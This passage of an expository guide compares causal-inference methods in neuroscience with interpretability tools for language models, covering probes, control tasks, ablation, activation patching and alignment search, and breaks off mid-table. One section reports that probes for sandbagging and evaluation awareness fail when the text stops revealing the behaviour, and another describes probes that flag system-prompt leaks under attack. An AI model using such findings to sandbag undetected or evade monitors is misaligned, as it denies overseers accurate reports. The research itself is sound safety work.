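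Friston's group had defended explicit models before Mehler and Kording wrote. Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues, including Friston, argued in *Effective connectivity* (2011) that discovering influence depends on biologically informed equations and on checks that the data can determine the parameters. A dynamic causal model (DCM) can also include a region that nobody recorded. Friston and colleagues give an example from anaesthesia research, in which a model with a hidden source in the thalamus, deep in the brain, explained recordings from the cortex better than models of the cortex alone.

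Mehler and Kording respond that such a comparison ranks only the models researchers thought to include, and that a different model may rank first in a larger set. This seems right, because odds of 20 to 1 for a model with a connection over a model without it are good evidence for the connection only if one of the two models is roughly correct. A third model, with an unrecorded common cause, might rank above both. Friston and colleagues themselves call the choice of which models to compare an outstanding issue for DCM.

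Reid and colleagues accept much of the premise but conclude that a measurement is still useful if it makes some patterns of influence less likely, even when many remain possible. For instance, if regions 1 and 2 are uncorrelated but each correlates with region 3, the most likely explanation is that both drive region 3.

Reid and colleagues recommend moving from plain correlation to partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two signals after removing what the other recorded signals explain. This eliminates false links due to recorded common causes and to chains, but it can create others. For example, suppose x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where x₁, x₂ and the noise are independent and have variance 1. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is zero, but their partial correlation given x₃ is −0.5, because for any given x₃ a higher x₁ implies a lower x₂ on average. Reid and colleagues therefore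 suggest dropping links that appear only in the partial correlations. A false link can still remain if two regions share a common cause and also both drive a third region.

They concede that direct stimulation is one of the few remedies for unrecorded common causes. They also want researchers to test every method on cases where the answer is known. The dispute with Mehler and Kording depends largely on such tests, because "narrowing the possibilities" could mean ruling out nearly all the wrong answers or hardly any.

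### A simulated network with every neuron recorded

In a simulation, the researcher can record every neuron and look up the true connections. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) simulates a ring of neurons in which the weight between any two depends only on their distance around the ring. A single number, r, scales all the weights. When r is small, the circuit behaves like a sensory area that mostly follows its input. At medium values it amplifies the input, and at large values it behaves like a memory circuit, with strong activity patterns of its own.

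In the strong regime, unconnected neurons became highly correlated, and the inference methods wrongly inferred connections between them. *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that a wide range of methods made the same kind of error. The error persisted with unlimited data from every cell, so unrecorded neurons cannot have been the cause. Das and Fiete trace it to a mismatch between the equations that generated the activity and those the inference method assumed, and some mismatch is inevitable with a real brain.

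*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* (2026) examines models that jointly estimate how neurons respond to a stimulus and to one another. Unrecorded activity that is correlated over time biases the estimates, and stronger coupling increases the bias.

To avoid the errors of passive recording, Das and Fiete propose a crude intervention. They would briefly suppress the circuit's activity with a simple input and record what happens shortly afterwards, while the circuit is still far from its usual state. According to the Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), this avoids the need to perturb and track neurons in detailed patterns. With enough such data, simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to undisturbed activity.

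### Finding the source of a seizure in rats

In *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008) tested Granger causality and DCM on fMRI scans of six rats from a strain that has spontaneous absence seizures. The seizures last about 20 seconds and recur about once a minute when the animal is at rest. Earlier electrode studies had traced them to a part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the face. David and colleagues checked whether each method would identify this area as the driver, rather than the thalamus or the striatum, which are both deep structures.

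Granger causality, applied directly to the fMRI signals, identified the striatum as the driver of the touch area of the cortex. F from the striatum to the touch area exceeded F in the opposite direction by 0.047 (p < 0.001). This result was due to differences in blood flow. The touch area became active first, but its blood response was abnormally slow, with a width of about 21 seconds at half its height, compared with 8.5 seconds in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus. When David and colleagues estimated the underlying neural activity and applied the same Granger test to those estimates, it identified the touch area as the driver of both other regions, with differences of 0.017 for the striatum (p = 0.038) and 0.032 for the thalamus (p = 0.002).

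DCM, which models blood flow as part of the fit, also identified the touch area as the driver across the group. In two of the six rats, the single best model had the striatum as the driver. But in one of these rats that model's lead was below the threshold of 3, and in the other the result disappeared when David and colleagues averaged over all models with the same driver.

For comparison, they placed electrodes in the same three regions in five other rats. On average, the first spike peaked in the touch area 5.5 milliseconds before it did in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before it did in the striatum, though in one rat the thalamus peaked 2.2 milliseconds before the touch area. A separate measure of synchrony between the electrodes also indicated that the touch area was the driver.

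The study by David and colleagues shows convincingly that ignoring blood flow can reverse an estimated direction of influence. It is weaker evidence that DCM measures influence, because the electrodes only recorded activity and did not stimulate it. The touch area was judged to be the source because it was active first, but a common cause that reached it sooner could produce the same order. David and colleagues do mention unpublished work in which blocking activity in the touch area with a toxin suppressed the seizures. They also chose regions whose roles were already fairly well understood, so the study did not test whether the methods can cope with an important region that nobody suspected.

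### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Stimulation can settle what passive recordings leave open. Timme and Casadiego (2014), in *Revealing Networks from Dynamics*, explain that a network's response to an outside push depends on both the push and the connections, so each response restricts what the connections can be. The two-unit system whose equal-time correlations are the same for every s is a good example. Add a constant input of 1 to the first unit and ignore the noise:

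0 = −x₁ + s x₂ + 1
0 = −s x₁ − x₂

The second equation gives x₂ = −s x₁, so the ratio of the two shifts determines s. If s = 2, the first unit settles at 0.2 and the second at −0.4.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how stimulating one neuron affects others in a millimetre-long worm that has 188 neurons in its head and a nearly complete wiring diagram. They engineered the worms' neurons to respond to purple light and to glow according to their calcium level, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded the others. Across 113 animals, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head.

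Of these pairs, 1,310 (6 per cent) showed a response reliable enough to pass a strict statistical test, and 11 per cent of those responses were inhibitory. Randi and colleagues call such pairs "functionally connected", but they measured influence, including effects that travel through other neurons. A second test identified pairs with reliably no response. Many pairs passed neither test, so 6 per cent is a lower bound.

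The wiring diagram predicted the responses only loosely. Directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other than neurons further apart in the diagram, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response. Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network from its wiring to account for indirect routes. The simulation matched the measured response sizes so poorly that R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was negative. The match remained poor after they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements.

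Part of the explanation is that neurons also release signalling molecules that diffuse to other cells without crossing a synapse. For example, stimulating the neuron RID activated three neuron types that the simulation predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that release these molecules poorly, the responses were weaker or absent. The mutants' responses also matched the wiring somewhat better overall. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in ordinary worms but reliably did not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside the wiring diagram.

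They then tried to predict which neurons' activity would correlate in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, and the wiring-based simulation did better. Predictions from the measured responses did best, especially when the simulation drove a selected set of six neurons instead of all of them. So knowing the influences helped to predict the correlations, which is the direction of inference that Razi and Friston consider possible.

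The atlas is an imperfect standard for judging other methods. The worms were immobilised during recording, and even when free to move, the engineered strain crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Responses varied between trials, sometimes in sign, so averaging them can hide an influence. Stimulating one neuron at a time cannot reveal effects that require two neurons to be active together.

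### When silencing an area misleads

A skill that disappears when an experimenter silences a brain area may not be produced by that area. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues compared temporarily silencing brain areas with permanently removing them in rats and songbirds. The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* (2015) describes strikingly different effects from the two procedures on the same areas. Temporary silencing disrupted behaviour that animals could still perform, or soon recovered, after permanent loss of the tissue.

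*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes how this happened in songbirds. Silencing one area impaired the behaviour indirectly, through its effect on a second area downstream. The behaviour recovered without the first area once the downstream area had readjusted its own activity.

A toy version has an upstream area that supplies a constant background n = 5 and a downstream unit that computes

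output = max(0, s + n − 5)

where s, which varies between 0 and 4, carries the song. Normally the output equals s. Setting n to zero silences the output completely, although n contains no information about the song. If the downstream unit later lowers its threshold from 5 to 0, the song returns. Neuroscientists call such a role permissive: the area lets others do their work but does not supply the content.

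Silencing the area stopped the behaviour, so the area does influence it. But this result alone does not show that the area stores or computes the behaviour.

Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a structure's normal role. *Methods matter*, a guide to such techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that loses one of them has only temporary difficulty making these movements, but the difficulty persists if it loses both. Recovery after a single lesion therefore does not show that the lost structure had no role in the intact animal. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* notes that silencing tissue beyond the target can exaggerate the target's importance, while silencing only part of the target can make it seem unimportant.

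### Lessons for probes and interventions

Strong interactions made unconnected neurons look connected in Das and Fiete's simulated ring, even with unlimited data from every neuron. By the same reasoning, probing every unit of an artificial network will not by itself show which units pass a variable on, because strongly interacting units can all carry traces of it.

For interventions, the replacement value matters as much as the target. In the toy song circuit, setting n to zero abolishes the output, but setting it to its average of 5 changes nothing. Together, these results show that the output depends on n's background level but gets no information about the song from n. The eye-movement studies suggest that when ablating a unit has no effect, researchers should ablate it together with its likely substitutes before concluding that it plays no part.

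## What probes and correlation graphs show in artificial networks

Anyone with a model's files can record every unit, without measurement noise, on as many inputs as they like. This removes the problem of unrecorded neurons, but not the problem of common causes in the input. Researchers can use the recordings to find which variables are decodable and where, as long as they rule out simpler explanations for a probe's success.

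### A probe study step by step

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning first. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for activations in this written reasoning that can lead the model to the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, from arithmetic to film recommendations.

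For each token of a model's reasoning, researchers in one study copied the activation into another run, where the prompt asked for the answer alone. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. The labels therefore come from an intervention, but the probe only has to predict them from recorded activations.

Researchers also had to choose which layer and token positions to probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas used every token of the reasoning and tried three late layers, reporting results for the middle layer. If a researcher tries 40 layers and reports the best test score, that score will be partly due to luck. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by choosing a layer in advance, at about 44 per cent of each model's depth. When they later tried ten depths, the chosen layer's score was within 0.004 of the best in every model. Researchers often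 use the last token of the prompt as the position. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses it throughout but, for one model, also reports the average score over all tokens.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a logistic probe with recovering and failed activations weighted equally. They divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. If they had split the data by token instead, a probe could have scored well just by recognising questions from its training data, because activations from the same piece of reasoning resemble each other.

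In Llama, 17 per cent of the activations were recovering, and in Qwen, 28 per cent were. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a probe that always predicted "failed" would be right 83 per cent of the time in Llama. The paper therefore uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen recovering activation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

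The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The weakest probe, for a causal judgement task in Qwen, scored 0.52. Probes also worked to some extent on tasks they were not trained on. In each model, 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks scored above chance, but the average in Llama was 0.71 for tasks of the same type and 0.65 for tasks of different types.

A probe can still get a score like this for more than one reason. If activations from easy questions recover more often, the probe can raise its score by telling easy questions from hard ones. Comparing activations only within the same question would remove that advantage.

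### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from its labels more than how the network organises information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by comparing a real task with a control task. For the real task, they trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random but fixed tag, so "table" might always count as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only memorise the tag for each word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

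| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost equally on the real task, but the control task shows that the large one could have reached a similar score largely by memorising. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3). *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, a LessWrong post, concludes more generally that a positive result from a more expressive probe is weaker evidence about the model and stronger evidence about the probe. A linear probe, by contrast, can miss information that is present as a product, like u₁u₂.

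Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because they can identify each word more easily there.

To look up a word's random tag, a probe must first identify the word using information from the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe with 74 per cent accuracy on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are unlike real ones. In English, "love" can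 be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so memorisation is the best strategy. These objections make selectivity hard to interpret as an exact quantity, but it still exposes a probe that can learn almost any labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as a standard check.

A different mistake is to credit training with something that was available in the input all along. To catch it, researchers run the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Suppose an untrained layer multiplies its input x by a random matrix R that has an inverse, so h = Rx. Then for any list of coefficients v,

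v·x = (R⁻ᵀv)·h

where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of R. Anything a linear probe could decode from the input, it can also decode from this untrained layer. If word counts are enough to predict whether a review is favourable, a probe on a random network may do well too. Only the margin over that baseline is evidence that training made the variable easier to decode. Hewitt and Liang recommend control tasks as a complement to this baseline, not as a replacement.

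A probe built from a small sample also needs a random direction as a baseline, because in a finite sample even a meaningless direction will usually show some correlation with the label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts, tests it on four separate datasets, and scores the same texts along a random direction for comparison.

### Cues in the text

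A probe can pass all these checks by detecting something in the text that happens to accompany the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one meant to test deductive reasoning, one inductive and one abductive (finding the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but each benchmark also had its own style. The researchers used a regression to predict the activations from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the response length, then subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3.

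Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation between the three types of reasoning, but their test would almost certainly have given that result regardless. Their data has only one benchmark for each type, so subtracting everything the benchmark's name predicts makes the average activation nearly equal across the types. A least-squares probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and c is their covariance with the label. The subtraction makes c close to zero, so the probe would fail even if the model represented the types of reasoning. Their results do show that with one benchmark per type, no probe can separate reasoning from style.

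A better design breaks the correlation between the cue and the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this for probes meant to detect whether a model represents its prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Tests usually have a rigid format, so the study uses a two-by-two dataset design that partly separates context from format. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

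When the text states the label outright, a probe can detect those words instead of the behaviour. For example, a system prompt may tell a model to perform badly, or the model may write that it will. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines this problem in probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the tokens that reveal the label lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The study also includes models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it. For these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

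The sandbagging probe was almost useless once the text no longer revealed the behaviour. A different probe might still detect the behaviour from the same activations. The specially trained models may also sandbag differently from models that are instructed to, which could explain part of the probe's drop in performance.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. This is much worse than guessing, since the probe now ranked the harmless request above the malicious one in more than 90% of pairs. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the edited prompts still contained information about the label.

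### What a decoder's weights and a unit's relevance show

A probe that passes these tests has shown that a variable is decodable from a layer, and it is tempting to look at its weights to see which units contain the variable. Haufe and colleagues give a numerical example of why this fails. In two brain signals, x₁ averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while x₂ averages zero in both. Within each condition, the signals have covariance matrix

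Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(3, 0), or equivalently (1, 2). It gives x₂, which has no information about the condition, twice the weight of x₁, which does. Including x₂ cancels noise and raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. Similarly, a classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may put a large weight on activity from before the stimulus, only to subtract the baseline.

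For a least-squares probe, w = Σ⁻¹c, so the correction described earlier, pattern = Σw, gives c, the covariance of each unit with the label. A researcher could compute c one unit at a time without training a probe. The unadjusted weights are safe to interpret only when the units are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say hardly ever happens in brain data. The problem also occurs in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that their probes' weights did not point along the difference between recovering and failed activations, so they used the two class averages in later experiments. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise prefers the difference of means for specifying a concept, and reports that results on an image dataset improved steadily as the direction moved from the probe towards that difference.

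Even a correct pattern does not settle the causal question. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* sets out what can be concluded from whether a unit's activity varies with the chosen variable and whether the best possible decoder gets worse without that unit. The conclusions depend on whether the variable is a stimulus, which comes before the activity, or a response, which comes after it.

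| Variable | Activity varies with it? | Decoder needs the unit? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Yes | – | The stimulus affects the unit |
| Stimulus | No | – | The stimulus does not affect the unit |
| Stimulus | Yes | No | The stimulus affects the unit only through other recorded units |
| Stimulus | No | Yes | The unit supplies context, such as noise to subtract |
| Response | Yes | – | The unit may influence the response, or both may have a common cause |
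| Response | No | – | The unit does not influence the response |
| Response | Yes | No | The unit does not influence the response directly |

Decoding results alone are inconclusive in both settings. The paper's example uses electrical recordings from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Combining the two kinds of model gave evidence that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the movement or visual areas, and that two higher areas changed only because of activity elsewhere.

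The rules for stimuli assume that the experimenter assigns the stimulus at random, for example by swapping one word in a prompt at random. A collection of labelled restaurant reviews does not meet this condition, because favourable reviews may also be shorter or come from different restaurants.

The rules also assume faithfulness, which means that influences never cancel so exactly that a dependence disappears. The product network from earlier violates this assumption. Reversing unit u₁ always reverses the output, but u₁ does not vary with the output, so the table would rule out any influence. The cancellation depends on r being +1 exactly half the time. If r took one value more often than the other, u₁ would correlate with the output and the rule would give the right answer.

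### Functional connectivity measured in language models

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured functional connectivity in the strict sense, as correlations between units. They treated a text as a recording session. As the model processes the text token by token, each neuron in a layer (meaning one entry of the layer's activation vector) produces a series of values. They calculated the correlation between the two series for every pair of neurons. In GPT-2, which has 768 neurons per layer, this gives 294,528 distinct correlations for each text.

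They then trained probes on these correlations to predict the model's perplexity on the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next token; a model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20. They used about 10,000 texts and kept a fifth for testing. In GPT-2, a linear probe on the correlations reached an R² of 0.85 and a small nonlinear probe reached 0.91. Probes on the activations reached 0.40 and 0.39. Even with 1 per cent of the links, R² stayed above 0.6. Correlations also did better than activations at predicting the year of an artwork or the location of a place.

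Zheng and colleagues computed the correlations from the activations, so their claim that the correlations contain much richer information than the activations cannot be literally true. A better explanation is that the two probes received different summaries. In the tests on artworks and places, the comparison probe received each neuron's average over the text, and averages can lose information that products preserve. In the product network, u₁ and u₂ both average zero, but the average of u₁u₂ equals the average of z. A correlation is essentially an average of products, so it gives even a linear probe access to this kind of information.

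The result also lacks some of the safeguards described above. Zheng and colleagues did not test an untrained network, which would show how much of the prediction depends on what the model learned. Text length is another possible cue, because it could affect both the correlations and the perplexity being predicted. The texts ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Correlations from shorter texts are noisier, and longer texts give the model more context, which tends to lower perplexity.

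Each graph covers a single layer, which is the most important fact for the comparison with neuroscience. In a transformer reading a fixed text, changing a neuron in layer 6 can affect layer 7 and above, but it cannot affect any other neuron in layer 6, at the same token or a later one. The effective connectivity between neurons in the same graph is therefore exactly zero, and every correlation comes from common causes in the text and the earlier layers. So a map of functional connectivity can be highly predictive even when its neurons do not influence one another.

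### What removing the hub neurons shows

Zheng and colleagues also intervened on "hub" neurons, those with the strongest correlations to the rest of the layer. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were the same for every text. They set 1 per cent of the neurons in a middle layer to zero at all tokens and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent, and removing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20 per cent. Removing the hubs lowered it most, by 45.4 per cent in the smallest of five models and 69.8 per cent in the largest.

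The ablation supports the claim that hubs are important neurons and that counting correlations finds important neurons better than looking for high activity does. The study also treats the result as causal evidence that the models use their correlation structure. However, setting a neuron to zero removes everything it passes to later layers, so the ablation cannot show whether the neuron's correlations with its neighbours matter. Removing a hub could do damage because later layers have large weights on it, for example, or because they rely on its usual average value, which correlations do not measure. The outcome also changed from perplexity in the probing experiment to MMLU in the ablation, so the ablation did not directly test the relationship that the probes had found.

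Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed a different method from brain imaging. Independent component analysis treats recorded signals as mixtures of a few hidden sources,

X = AS

where X contains the recorded signals, S the sources and A the strength of each source in each signal. The method looks for sources that are as statistically independent as possible. The neurons in which a source is strong form a functional network. Liu and colleagues applied this to neurons from all layers together, so unlike the single-layer graphs, their networks can include neurons that influence one another.

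Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts and checked how often similar ones appeared in 100 other texts. They counted two networks as similar if the shared neurons made up more than 20 per cent of the two networks' combined set of neurons. GPT-2's networks recurred often. In ChatGLM3, a larger model, most templates never recurred, and the most frequent one appeared eight times. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and that ten components are too few to capture them. That may be right, but the evidence that these networks are stable comes mainly from the smaller models.

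In GPT-2, removing ten functional networks, which together contained under 2 per cent of the neurons, lowered accuracy at classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable from 92 to 54 per cent. Removing a random 15 per cent of neurons lowered it only to 91 per cent. On a news task, removing one network of 36 neurons cut accuracy from 86 to 57 per cent, while removing another of 37 hardly changed it. Neurons can therefore belong to a functional network without being important to the task.

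The random comparison is also weaker than it looks. Most of the neurons in the networks were in later layers, and the method tends to select neurons with large fluctuations because these have larger entries in A. A fairer control would remove random neurons with similar activity from the same layers.

In the larger models, removing the neurons reduced performance too much to show what the networks do. Qwen's accuracy on film reviews fell from 84 per cent to zero, below the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing between two options, because the model had stopped producing usable answers. When removing neurons has that effect, almost any capacity would seem to depend on them.

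### When prediction is enough

Some applications do not require claims about influence. Haufe and colleagues contrast their surgeon with a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, which only has to detect what the patient intends. Accurate decoding matters more here than interpretable weights, and a signal that only cancels noise is useful.

*I've Decided to Leak* (2025) describes linear probes that predict whether a language model is about to reveal its confidential system prompt. The probes read the model's activations before it writes its first token, and they reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on system prompts and attacks that were not in their training data. An operator can use the prediction to block the response, whether or not the probe's direction influences what the model writes.

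Such a probe stops working if the dependence changes. A probe that relies on particular words may miss a reworded attack, as the results on malicious requests suggest. Testing on new examples protects against this only if they differ from the training data in the ways that matter in use, and new texts in the same format may not.

AUROC also does not show how many of a detector's alarms will be false when leaks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of leaks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 would cause a leak, then among 100,000 prompts the detector catches 90 of the 100 leaks but also raises 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

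A probe also stops working when the model is replaced, because the new model's activations have different coordinates. However, operators may not need to label new data. Sadeghi and Becker used unlabelled neutral text to fit a linear map between the activations of two models from different families, then used the map to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes achieved 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probes.

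## What setting activations shows, and how it can mislead

Researchers change activations and watch the output to find out whether a network uses a variable that a probe can decode. The common procedures differ in what value they insert and in which later parts of the network can change in response, so they test different things.

### Ablation

An ablation tests whether the output depends on what a component contributes. To ablate a direction d of length 1 instead of a whole unit, the researcher removes only the part of h that lies along it:

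h − (d·h)d

A mean ablation then adds back the average of that part.

The effect of an ablation depends on whether the unit's activation is replaced with zero, an average or a resampled value. As in the toy song circuit, setting the unit to zero can remove a constant background that later layers depend on, while setting it to its average removes only what varies with the input. Resampling keeps the unit in its usual range but inserts information about another input, which may push the output towards that input's answer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats these as distinct operations that pick out different components. A report that ablation lowered accuracy is therefore incomplete without the replacement value.

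### Activation patching in both directions

For the earlier prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, a convenient measure of the output is the logit difference, here the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and −2 on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run). The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 2.5. The patching score is

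recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5/6 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. The score depends on how the researcher measures the output. If the researcher instead uses the probability of "Paris" when only these two answers are possible, the three runs give 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92, and the same patch recovers 93 per cent.

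Patching an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the clean run's answer. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary for that answer. The two tests can give different results. Suppose units a and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is y = max(a, b). Copying the clean a into the corrupted run gives y = 1, a full recovery, but copying the corrupted a into the clean run changes nothing because b is still 1. If the output is y = min(a, b) instead, copying the clean a into the corrupted run leaves y at 0, and copying the corrupted a into the clean run lowers y from 1 to 0. Recovery scores also don't measure each unit's share of the effect, since a and b each score 1 in the max network.

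### Total, indirect and direct effects

Changing the prompt from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower raises the logit difference by 6, which is the total effect of the change in input. Patching the one activation while keeping the Colosseum prompt raises it by 4.5, which is the indirect effect through that activation. The indirect effect is the influence defined earlier, with another run's activation h′ as the inserted value and a chosen measure m, here the logit difference, as the output. The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

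A patched activation can itself reach the output by several routes. Path patching measures one of them at a time. Let

b = 3a
y = 2a + b

Patching a from 0 to 1 raises y by 5. To measure the direct route, the researcher gives y the new value of a but holds b at 0, and y rises by 2. To measure the route through b, the researcher first computes b with a set to 1, which gives b = 3, and then inserts that value into a run where a is still 0. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes path patching as a recursive intervention, because the value for one patch comes from a run that already contains another. The direct effect of 2 is the closest counterpart to the neuroscientists' coefficient a₁₂.

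In a large network, the standard versions are less selective than this example. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that these versions usually replace a whole set of paths that share certain connections. One entry in that shared task isolated single paths from input to output.

### Steering and gradients

Steering (adding αd to h) tests whether a push along d moves the output in a predictable way, which can be true even if the network never uses d on its own. Because the operation is an addition, researchers can combine several pushes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) does this in a transformer that predicts moves in a board game, using a probe direction w for each square it wants to change:

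h + α₁w₁/|w₁| + α₂w₂/|w₂| + …

Dividing by the length of w leaves α to set the size of the push.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, the list of slopes of m at the original activation:

estimated effect = (h′ − h) · gradient of m

The gradient measures only local sensitivity. Suppose m = max(0, h − 1) and a patch changes h from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the slope at h = 0 is zero, so the gradient estimate is also zero. Averaging the slope over several points along the way gives a closer estimate. At 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slopes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the estimate becomes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *MIB* because the plain estimate is poor, and they also use five steps.

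### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement a simpler algorithm. For example, an algorithm for two-digit addition might have a variable that records whether to carry the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so running the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32 instead of 42.

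If a network implements this variable, some part of its activations should behave the same way. Copying that part from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the network answer 32. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two agree under every such intervention that the definition allows.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right part of the activations. It trains a rotation R, which describes the same activation in new coordinates, and swaps the first k of them:

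ĥ = Rᵀ[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

The matrix D has k ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it selects the coordinates to swap. When k = 1 and d is the first row of R, this reduces to

ĥ = h_base + (d·(h_source − h_base))d

Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts R to minimise

loss = −average of log p(algorithm's answer | ĥ)

The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of new input pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that rotation-based DAS and sparse autoencoders both produce linear features, whose values come from projecting an activation onto a line. In training, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, while DAS learns from the network's outputs after each swap.

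### How MIB compares methods

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for circuits and one for variables. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. The benchmark's four tasks are arithmetic, two sets of multiple-choice questions, and indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence like "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a pen to" with "Ann". The main models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

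To test a circuit, the benchmark patches everything outside it with activations from a different input and computes

f = (m for the circuit − m for an empty circuit) / (m for the full model − m for an empty circuit)

This has the same form as the recovery score. One of the two circuit metrics is the average gap between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. These are the gaps for some of the methods on indirect object identification, where lower is better:

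| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
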